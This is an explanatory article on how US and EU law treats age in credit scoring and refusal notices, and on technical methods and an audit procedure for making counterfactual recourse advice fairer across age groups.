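The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has prohibited age discrimination in lending since 1976, along with discrimination by race, religion, sex and several other characteristics. But lenders may still consider age, though not race or sex, in a credit scoring system that is "demonstrably and statistically sound". Broadly, the lender has to build the system from earlier applicants' records and check it by accepted statistical methods.

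The details are in Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes and interprets. Under *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a sound scoring system may use age to predict repayment as long as it doesn't count age against anyone 62 or older. If the lender awards points by age group, people 62 or older must get at least as many as the best-treated younger group.

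The invented lender's first rule passes this test because it adds 0.1 points per year, so a 62-year-old gets more points for age than any younger applicant. If the lender's statistics are sound, it can legally give A 2.5 fewer points than a 50-year-old with the same finances. In Kothari and colleagues' example, the most accurate model refused only reapplicants aged 60 or over. That pattern would break the regulation, because the group includes people over 62.

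Lenders may therefore favour applicants aged 62 or over as much as they like, but a programme that gives younger people better terms must meet the conditions for a special purpose credit programme, a scheme for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit.

A loan officer who decides case by case has less freedom to use age. The officer can't refuse someone for being 60, but can use age to interpret other facts. A short employment record, for example, means less if the applicant has only just started working. BankersOnline's *Credit scoring systems under Reg B* points out that the regulation recognises only two kinds of system, sound scoring and judgmental. A lender therefore can't add age to an untested machine learning model and rely on the exception for scoring.

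The law makes no such exception for race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, which lenders generally can't consider in any aspect of a loan. Regulation B also rules out a few inputs that aren't protected attributes, such as whether a telephone is listed in the consumer's name. A US lender therefore probably couldn't use the models behind the German Credit examples that advise applicants to register a telephone.

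### Why age may have to appear among the reasons

A lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires these reasons to describe the factors the lender actually scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see how it relates to repaying a loan. For instance, a lender that automatically refuses minors must tell them that their age is the reason.

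Lenders can choose how to identify the principal reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose that those people are 40, earn $45,000 and owe $10,000 on average:

| Factor | A's points | Average points of those who just passed | A's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Income | 8 | 9 | 1 |
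| Debt | −3 | −3 | 0 |

Age accounts for most of A's shortfall, so the lender must name it as a reason, even though A can't change it. Debt isn't a reason, because A owes no more than the applicants who barely passed, but paying off $8,333 of it would still get A the loan.

Suppose the lender runs a search with age held fixed and sends A only the resulting advice, to earn $12,500 more. The advice is accurate, but it would probably be unlawful as a statement of reasons because it leaves out the main reason. The lender could solve this by sending both the advice and the main reason.

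The required reasons can also be very short. Under the commentary, lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted. They can write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the residence was too short. A's letter might therefore list only "age" and "income". It wouldn't have to mention that A would have qualified at 50, which is what A would most want to know to understand or question the use of age. The lender may add that federal law permits certain scoring systems to consider age.

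The method can determine whether age appears among the reasons. Lenders may instead compare an applicant with everyone who applied. If the average applicant is 28 and earns $60,000, A's shortfall is 4 points for income but only 0.3 for age. The commentary doesn't fix the number of reasons a lender must give, but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help. In a model with 30 inputs, a factor with such a small shortfall could easily be left off the list.

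None of this changes if age is only held fixed when computing advice, since the lender still scores age. If age is removed from the model, the lender can no longer give it as a reason, because it can give only factors that it scored. A's letter might then list "length of credit history", which would be accurate even though some of that input's weight came from its correlation with age.

Some lenders score people in their twenties or younger on one scorecard and everyone else on another, with different weights. If the second card covers a wide age range that includes elderly people, Regulation B doesn't treat the system as scoring age. The lender could argue that it needn't list age among its reasons for denying credit, even though applicant A might have passed on the other card. The regulation's commentary on reasons doesn't settle whether the lender would be right.

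### The withdrawn circulars on algorithms

The CFPB issued two circulars about reasons for refusals. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered decisions based on complex algorithms, and *Circular 2023-03* (2023) covered the proper use of the CFPB's sample forms. The agency withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

Withdrawing the guidance didn't change the statute, the regulation or the official commentary, so lenders still have to give their actual reasons, however complicated their models are. They have lost only the agency's explanation of how the duty applies to algorithms.

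The 2023 circular also described the notices as an educational tool that helps people improve their credit status or correct a lender's mistakes. That is the notices' purpose, but the rules on their contents require only reasons, not advice.

### What happens to proxies?

Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", usually called disparate impact. A lender could break the law without meaning to discriminate if a neutral practice disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender had a defence if the practice met a legitimate business need that no less harmful practice could reasonably meet as well.

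The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule issued on April 22, removed this test. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule took effect on July 21, and the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement. The CFPB now reads ECOA as prohibiting neutral criteria only if they act as proxies that a lender designed or applied intending to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic.

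The difference is important because a lender that deletes an attribute and refits its model can create proxies without intending to. Under the old test, a group that the new model harmed could have pointed to a similarly accurate model that did less harm. That comparison now matters much less, unless it helps show what the lender intended.

The CFPB bases its decision on the wording of ECOA. The Fair Housing Act prohibits actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home to someone because of a protected characteristic, and the Supreme Court has read those words as referring to effects. ECOA has no similar phrase. The agency also considers ECOA's exception for scoring systems that use age. The exception makes sense even if ECOA has no effects test, because without it a lender that scored age would be intentionally discriminating by age.

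Opponents of the proposal cited a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and decades of agency interpretation based on it. A few appeals courts have accepted or assumed that ECOA covers disparate impact, though without much analysis of the statute's text. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, and most came from individuals.

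Several commenters warned that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that deliberate proxies are still unlawful and that disparate-impact claims could discourage lenders from using AI to expand access to credit. Neither point answers the concern about proxies that nobody chose. The agency's stronger reply is that it can't add a kind of liability that Congress left out, but the courts must decide whether Congress did leave it out.

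Courts may soon have to answer this question. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in federal court on October 29, 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes a civil rights group's challenge as the second such case.

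Other laws still allow disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act does, and the CFPB acknowledges that some state laws do too. However, the Fair Housing Act's protected characteristics include race but not age, so it is much less useful for complaints about age discrimination.

Losing the effects test probably changes little for A, because a lender with a sound scoring system could already consider age directly. Older applicants have more to lose. A lender can't deduct points for being 70, but another input might have nearly the same effect, and a 70-year-old challenging that input under ECOA would now have to show that the lender intended the effect.

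State law could help, depending on where the applicant lives. New Jersey's disparate-impact rules took effect in late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association is trying to stop them (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that civil rights protections in lending and other areas remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

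### Explanations in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case about the refused phone contract, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula isn't enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person can see.

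If the company used someone's date of birth, it could hardly explain its procedure properly without mentioning age. The Court suggested telling people what change in their data would have changed the result, and it didn't limit this to changes they can make. "You would have been approved at 50" would therefore fit the suggestion as well as a sentence about income. Counterfactual explanations are one way for a company to make its explanation clear enough, but the Court didn't require them.

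The GDPR right applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers some decisions in which a person takes part. It applies when someone uses the output of certain high-risk systems, including systems for assessing creditworthiness, to make a decision that significantly affects another person. If the affected person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If age was one of those elements, an honest explanation would have to include it. Like the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the explanation to recommend anything.

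Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems. For credit scoring, the delay would last until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would keep the date for Article 86 but postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, people could be unable to rely on it in practice until the classification rules apply.

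### Is there a right to recourse?

Neither ECOA nor these EU provisions guarantee the "right to recourse" that some technical papers refer to, if recourse means being able to get a different decision by changing things within one's power. A lender has to explain its decision, but it doesn't have to tell people what to do next or use a model that gives everyone a feasible way to qualify.

Applicant B has no debt and can't get a big enough raise. By the method used for A, B's principal reasons are also income and age, so the two letters could be identical, even though A can qualify by paying off debt and B has no realistic way to qualify. The lender would have met its duty to give reasons in both cases.

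People have some rights to dispute a decision, which is different from getting advice on how to change the outcome. Under the GDPR, someone subject to a permitted automated decision can usually ask for human involvement, give their point of view and contest the result. In the United States, a lender that considers credit history must also, if the applicant asks, consider information suggesting that the history doesn't reflect their creditworthiness.

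This could help the 50-year-old who had moved from abroad and had only two years of credit history. Under the rule without age, that applicant needed an $18,000 raise. Showing the lender records of loans repaid in another country might be a much easier way to get the decision reversed, although the lender only has to consider them and may still refuse. The letter might not mention this option, so the applicant would have to know to ask.

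### Using protected attributes to test or correct a model

Regulation B lets lenders use some information to test how they treat different groups, even if they can't use it when evaluating applications. Differences in treatment by age are easier to test for, since lenders can generally ask applicants their age.

Many lenders don't record race and have to estimate it, for example from names, as Coots and colleagues did. Commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could still use such estimates to check their compliance. The agency declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over the other laws involved. Its refusal doesn't ban the practice. But in the same rule, the agency expressed concern about lenders that analyse results by group and then change their policies to reduce disparities, so a cautious lender may decide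 not to do the analysis.

Using a protected attribute to correct a model is legally riskier than using it to test one. Coots and colleagues found that adding race and gender made predictions of default fit each group better, but a US lender can't use those predictions to decide who gets a loan. The same prohibition would apply to Kleinberg and colleagues' proposal to set different thresholds for different groups if the groups were based on race or sex. The law is less strict about age, so a lender could probably fit a sound scoring system with age included and then score everyone as a 40-year-old, as Pope and Sydnor's method would suggest.

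Developers might try to avoid the prohibition by using a protected attribute only in training, so that the finished model uses only neutral inputs. This approach is also doubtful under the 2026 wording, which covers proxies intended to advantage people as well as those intended to harm them. A lender that deliberately gave weight to something like hair length to approve more women could be discriminating intentionally.

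Special purpose credit programmes used to give for-profit lenders another way to help particular groups. The April rule, explained in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, stops these lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. Age isn't on that list, so a programme for young borrowers may still be possible if it meets the other conditions.

In its case against New Jersey, the Mortgage Bankers Association argues that the state's rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). State and federal law do conflict if the only way to reduce a disparity is to treat applicants differently by race. The argument is much less convincing where a lender can switch to a similarly accurate model that applies the same rule to everyone and excludes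 fewer people.

In the EU, the GDPR restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 10 of the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data wouldn't work and the providers meet conditions on security and deletion. Age and sex aren't in the GDPR's sensitive categories, so a lender doesn't need this exception to check whether its model disadvantages young people. It still needs a lawful basis for using their data.

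## What can developers do to make the advice fairer?

The law may limit how a lender uses age, but it doesn't require the lender to make approval equally easy to reach for young and old applicants. A lender that wants to do so can replace inputs or retrain the model, which changes how many points applicants fall short by and how many each input is worth. It can also recommend different changes, or offer practical support so that the same change takes less effort.

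The studies that proposed the technical remedies tested them on stored or simulated records. None had people try to follow the advice, so a "lower cost" in their results means only that the advice requires a smaller change to a record.

### Replacing an input that never changes

Ustun and colleagues traced the fixed predictions in their credit card data to a variable that records whether someone has ever defaulted. The developer could replace it with one that records only recent defaults. Suppose the invented lender takes off 4 points for any past default. Applicant D is 40, earns $40,000, has no debt and defaulted ten years ago. D scores 8 + 4 − 10 − 4 = −2, and the $5,000 raise that the lender considers realistic would add only 1 point. If defaults counted for just three years, D would score 2 and get the loan.

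The lender needs the date of each default but no protected attributes. It also has to refit the model. A recent default probably predicts repayment problems better than an old one, so the new penalty may be more than 4 points. People who have just defaulted could then be worse off for three years, after which the penalty ends. If old defaults still help to predict repayment, the model will also lose some accuracy.

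Developers can replace some proxies for age with measures that cover only a recent period. For example, a lender could replace total years of credit history with the payment record for the past 24 months, which a 25-year-old can build as quickly as a 50-year-old. The lender would have to test whether the shorter record predicts repayment as well as the length of credit history does.

### Training the model to rely less on age

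*Counterfactual Training* goes further and builds the restriction on age into the training itself. In each round, the computer searches for counterfactuals against the model as it currently stands, holding age fixed. It pairs each finished counterfactual $x'$ with a real person $x^+$ from the desired class, such as a borrower who repaid, and adds a penalty of $s(x') - s(x^+)$, where $s$ is the model's score for that class. To reduce the penalty, the model has to score the real borrower higher and the artificial record lower. In a linear model, the penalty is

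$$\sum_j w_j\,(x'_j - x^+_j)$$

Suppose the counterfactual is 25 and earns $52,500, and the real borrower is 45 and earns $60,000. The computer could reduce the penalty by giving more weight to income or to age. To rule out age, the method treats the real borrower as 25 too. The age difference is then zero, so this penalty affects only the weight on income.

The model can still use age, because the ordinary part of the training rewards accurate predictions. The paper proves only that the model becomes less sensitive to age relative to its other inputs, and the proof needs strong assumptions. The classifier must be linear. Within each class, every input must follow a normal distribution, with the same spread in all classes and no correlation between inputs. At least one changeable input must also help distinguish the classes.

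The assumption about correlation is especially unrealistic in lending. Among borrowers who repaid, the older ones usually have longer credit histories, so the proof doesn't cover a model that uses length of credit history, which is a proxy for age. The paper warns that proxies can undermine the protection.

The experiments compared small neural networks trained in this way with conventionally trained ones. These are the results for the four real tabular datasets, with age held fixed in the search:

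| Dataset | Average cost of recourse | Sensitivity to age | Searches that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 3.04 → 1.03 (−66%) | 0.16 → 0.71 | 100% → 97% |
| California housing | 2.46 → 1.37 (−44%) | 0.05 → 0.04 | 100% → 100% |
| Credit card default | 2.29 → 2.70 (+18%) | 0.20 → 0.00 | 100% → 74% |
| Adult | 2.28 → 2.19 (not significant) | 0.74 → 0.48 | 99% → 70% |

Relying less on age can't by itself explain the lower cost of the advice. The largest fall in cost came on the one dataset where the model became *more* sensitive to age, and on the credit card data the cost rose even though the model stopped using age altogether. The method also penalises unrealistic counterfactuals and predictions that flip after tiny changes, so comparing it with conventional training can't separate these effects. The paper attributes the higher cost on the credit card data mainly to requiring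 realistic counterfactuals, which tend to be further away.

*Counterfactual Training* offers several possible explanations for the Give Me Some Credit result: the data may violate the assumptions, other parts of the training may outweigh the protection of age, or the measure of sensitivity may not suit this dataset. Give Me Some Credit was also the only dataset where accuracy fell substantially. The California dataset describes districts, and its age variable is the age of the houses, so that result doesn't concern people's ages.

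The average costs cover only searches that succeeded. On the Adult dataset, the averages leave out 30% of cases for the new model and 1% for the old one, and the missing cases may well be the hardest. Longer searches would succeed in more of these cases.

Nor do these averages show whether young people gained at the expense of older ones. Suppose the invented lender halves the weight on age and sets the constant at −8, which leaves a 40-year-old's score unchanged:

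| Applicant | Raise needed before | Raise needed after |
|---|---|---|
| A (25) | $12,500 | $8,750 |
| B (25) | $7,500 | $3,750 |
| 50-year-old with A's finances | None | $2,500 |

B now has recourse because the lender considers a $5,000 raise realistic, but the 50-year-old loses the loan. Whether this is an improvement depends partly on how well age predicted repayment.

To use the method, a developer needs people's ages and a list of inputs that people can't change. The developer doesn't have to use it from the start of training, because it also worked when applied only to the second half. According to the paper, model owners could misuse the method to make the model rely more on inputs that some groups find harder to change, such as education or type of employment.

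### Equalising the average cost

Gupta and colleagues' method, by contrast, directly targets the difference between groups. It adds a condition to training so that refused people in each group are, on average, about equally far from approval. The developer can set how much accuracy to give up for this, but needs to know everyone's group during training.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the method on six simulated datasets. On one where the true rule was linear, the gap between the groups' average distances fell from 0.96 to 0.04, but accuracy fell from about 87% to 68%. Accuracy fell by similar amounts on the other two linear datasets. On the three nonlinear datasets, accuracy hardly changed, but the gaps were already tiny, and one of them rose from 0.04 to 0.37.

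These results show only the gaps between groups, and a model can also close a gap by making the better-off group need bigger changes. For example, Barrainkua and colleagues used the correction to approve equal shares of good customers in each group, but it hurt both age groups, as it had both sexes. In German Credit, a linear model already approved about the same share of good customers aged 30 or under as of older ones. After the correction, the two shares were still only two percentage points apart, but the lower share had fallen from 77% to 8%.

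### Using only what age doesn't affect

Von Kügelgen and colleagues propose restricting the model to inputs that the protected attribute doesn't influence, even indirectly. If age affects none of the inputs, a person would have the same inputs had they been a different age, and would need the same change. To choose these inputs, the developer needs only a diagram of what influences what, not a full set of causal equations.

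The guarantee also requires that both twins can make the same changes and that the changes are equally hard for them. If the law or social pressure keeps one twin's group out of certain jobs, advice to take such a job won't help both twins equally, whatever inputs the model uses.

In the simulations, the difference between twins fell to zero, as expected from the proof. But accuracy dropped from 86–91% to 58–67%, because the model had lost most of its useful inputs. A lender trying this with age would have very few inputs left, since age influences income, savings, debts and credit history.

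A second version keeps the part of each input that the protected attribute doesn't explain, the leftover term $u$ in the causal model. Suppose people typically earn $35,000 at 25 and $55,000 at 50. A's $40,000 becomes +$5,000, while the same income becomes −$15,000 for a 50-year-old. In the simulations, this version kept accuracy at about its original level and still eliminated the difference between twins. However, the researchers wrote the equations themselves, so they could give the model the true values of $u$. They describe this accuracy as an upper limit because a real lender would have to estimate $u$.

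The gap between group averages didn't reliably shrink either. On one dataset it rose from 0.40 to 0.58, though each average came from only 50 people.

This version would help A, but partly by treating the 50-year-old's $40,000 as worth less, even though it would cover loan payments just as well. The lender would also have to use each applicant's age to calculate the adjusted income, so any legal limits on using age would apply.

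### Giving more weight to people the model wrongly refuses

Barrainkua and colleagues developed a method called MISOB, which tries to reduce social burden for everyone instead of equalising it. It works as follows:

1. Train the model in the usual way for a while.
2. Find the people in the training data who are qualified but whom the model refuses, and calculate each one's cost of recourse. This is their burden, $b_i$. Everyone else's burden is zero.
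3. Give each person a weight based on their share of the total burden.
4. Train the model again, counting errors about people with larger weights more heavily. Then return to step 2.

The weight is

$$\text{weight}_i = 1 + \alpha N\,\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the burden counts. With 1,000 borrowers and $\alpha = 0.3$, someone who bears 1% of the total burden gets a weight of 1 + 0.3 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 4. The model then treats a mistake about that person as four times as serious as a mistake about someone with no burden.

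The method doesn't require data on anyone's group. If the model wrongly refuses young people more often, or leaves them further from approval, the method gives them more weight. But the developer still needs people's ages to check whether the method has worked.

On the Adult dataset, with Wachter and colleagues' search, MISOB reduced the burden on the worse-off sex from 1.29 to 0.79. The gap between the sexes grew from 0.04 to 0.21 because the other sex's burden fell by more. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have counted this as a failure, even though both sexes were better off and accuracy didn't fall.

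Barrainkua and colleagues also tested it with age, again dividing people at 30. These are the results with the same search. Both the burden and the share of good customers approved are for whichever age group did worse:

| Dataset and model | Social burden | Good customers approved | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, linear | 1.14 → 0.11 | 77% → 92% | 65% → 67% |
| German Credit, neural network | 15.69 → 1.07 | 75% → 84% | 62% → 62% |
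| Give Me Some Credit, linear | 2.75 → 1.63 | 17% → 54% | 51% → 56% |
| Give Me Some Credit, neural network | 1.78 → 1.32 | 30% → 55% | 56% → 59% |

The burden fell in every case, but this isn't strong evidence because the models were so poor. The researchers had balanced Give Me Some Credit so that half the people got into financial difficulty, so a coin toss would be right half the time. In German Credit, 700 of the 1,000 people were good customers, so approving everyone would have been more accurate than any of these models. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 45 for the 15.69 figure.

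MISOB adds weight only to qualified people whom the model refuses, so it pushes the model towards approving more applicants. With the linear model on Give Me Some Credit, the approval rate in the age group with the lower rate rose from 16% to 51%. A lender might get much of the same benefit by lowering its approval threshold, but the experiments compared MISOB only with an ordinary model and with the correction for equal approval of good customers. More approvals may also mean more loans to people who can't repay, which hurts them as well as the lender.

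If the lender refused most young applicants in the past, it will have repayment records for few of them, so MISOB can give extra weight only to those few.

### Choosing which recommendations to show

Developers can choose which changes to recommend without changing the model. In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a numerical reward, to create a list of up to five changes for all the people a model refuses.

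Under their condition for individuals, each person picks the easiest change on the list that works for them, and about the same share of each group must find one. One of their conditions for groups requires the number of changes that work for at least 60% of a group to be the same for both groups. A "hybrid" version combines the two conditions.

They tested this on Adult, with race as the protected attribute, and on criminal justice and Alzheimer's datasets, with gender. With the hybrid version, the following shares of each group could find a change that worked:

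| Dataset | One group | The other group |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 99% | 100% |
| Criminal justice | 98% | 92% |
| Alzheimer's | 85% | 86% |

In the Alzheimer's dataset, the share of patients who found a change on their list rose to between 92% and 100% when each of three clusters of similar patients had its own list. Equalising only the number of widely effective changes did much worse, as about 61% of each gender found a change on the single list.

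No list can make approval easier than the model allows. The shared list offered more equal choices but left some people without a working change. DiCE, which tailors its suggestions to each person, found one for everyone in the Adult and Alzheimer's datasets.

A program can also equalize the groups' choices by hiding useful options. The reward adds one point for each widely effective change that each group has and subtracts one point for each change by which the groups' totals differ. Removing a change that works only for the better-served group loses one point and gains one back, so these parts of the reward give the program no reason to keep it. Hiding that change would hurt one group without helping the other, so it would be better to keep it and look for one that works for the other group.

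The choice of actionable features also matters. In the criminal justice data, Ezzeddine and colleagues let the program change a person's "age at latest arrest", which someone could alter only by getting arrested again. For Alzheimer's, the program could raise patients' scores on tests of memory and everyday functioning. Those scores measure symptoms, so advice to raise them isn't a treatment. The high success rates on these two datasets are therefore poor evidence that the method gives good advice.

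### Keeping advice valid without asking for more

Advice designed to stay valid when a lender updates its model tends to require more of people in smaller groups. Ganesh and colleagues argue that the lender should share the work of keeping the advice valid. When the lender updates its model, it can train several that are about equally accurate and deploy the one that keeps the most of its past advice valid.

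Suppose one person's advice has a probability $p$ of remaining valid under a randomly chosen model of this kind. If the lender trains $k$ of them independently, the chance that at least one honours the advice is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.5$ and three models, this is 87.5%. But the formula applies to one person, and the lender has to use the same model for everyone. If A and B both follow their advice, the model that approves A may still reject B.

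The researchers tested a practical version on their 39 datasets. For each update, they trained 100 models, kept those that fitted the data about equally well, and chose the one that kept the largest share of the advice valid. Choosing from ten models kept more advice valid than taking one at random, and choosing from 100 kept even more valid, without making the advice more demanding. Gains were largest where a moderate share of the advice would have stayed valid anyway, and choosing between models hardly helped where almost none would have.

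This rule can still favour the majority. Suppose a lender has advised 80 older applicants and 20 young ones. With one new model, it would honour its advice to 76 of the older applicants and 8 of the young ones, and with another, to 64 and 18. The lender would choose the first model because it could then honour its advice to 84 people instead of 82, although it would fail most of the young applicants. It could instead choose the model with the best result for the worse-served group, but it would need to know applicants' ages.

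Developers often train several models anyway, so the extra work may be small. However, the benefit applies only to the lender that gave the advice, and following that advice may not satisfy a different lender.

The contract that Wachter and colleagues suggest is simpler and offers more certainty, but the lender and the borrower would share the risk that the new model's refusal of the loan was correct.

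### Making the change easier to achieve

Retraining the model may do little if the main problem is that groups start from very different circumstances. In a simulation by Bynum and colleagues, even random hiring couldn't give applicants equal opportunities. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest policies such as subsidies or tax breaks for particular groups as an alternative to changing the classifier.

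When a system advises students to retake a standardised test, a university could pay for tutoring and test fees for those who can't afford them. Following the advice would then take these students less effort, without changing the advice itself or any student's required score. Somebody would have to pay for the programme, though.

The type of support matters. Affordable childcare might let B work more hours, which would raise B's income and make B more likely to repay. A short-term gift that increased an applicant's bank balance on the day they applied would improve their record without improving their finances for long. If many applicants received such gifts, bank balances would become a less reliable guide to repayment.

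A lender can decide who gets help without using protected attributes. For example, it could offer help to anyone with a low income or a short credit history, which would avoid some of the legal problems with programmes for particular groups. It could also test whether the help works by offering it to a random selection of refused applicants and comparing their later approvals and repayments with those of the other refused applicants.

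### How to combine the audit and the advice

A lender can audit its model and compute advice from it in a single procedure:

1. Classify every input as immutable, conditionally immutable, actionable or unsuitable for advice. Let applicants add their own limits.
2. Run the audit. For every applicant, including those the model approved, change only their age and record whether the decision changes. If the model doesn't use age, this test will find nothing, so the comparison in step 4 becomes essential.
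3. Compute the advice with age held fixed, or let age rise only by the time needed to follow the advice. Enter the recommended values into the model to check that they work. If no feasible change would be enough, record a fixed prediction.
4. Compare age groups. Look at how many people the model refuses, how many have no recourse, and how much the others would have to change. Among past borrowers who repaid, compare the social burden too.
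5. If one group does worse, start by replacing permanent inputs and comparing equally accurate models. Consider retraining, for example with MISOB, or practical support if that isn't enough. After each change to the model, repeat steps 2 to 4 and record every group's results before and after. Don't accept a change whose only effect is to make the better-off group's results worse.
6. Give each refused applicant the advice and their own result from the audit, in separate parts of the letter.
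7. Follow up. Find out how many people in each age group tried to follow the advice, how many then got the loan, and how many repaid it.

If the lender kept its first rule, it would tell A in the letter that earning $12,500 more or owing $8,333 less would be enough, as long as the other inputs stayed the same. It would also promise to honour this until a certain date. In the part about the audit, it would explain that age lowered A's score and that A would have qualified at 50 with the same finances.

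In B's letter, the lender would explain that no raise it considers realistic would currently be enough, and that B would have qualified at 40 with the same finances. The lender would also ask B to get in touch if a $7,500 raise is possible, since B may have a job offer that the lender doesn't know about.
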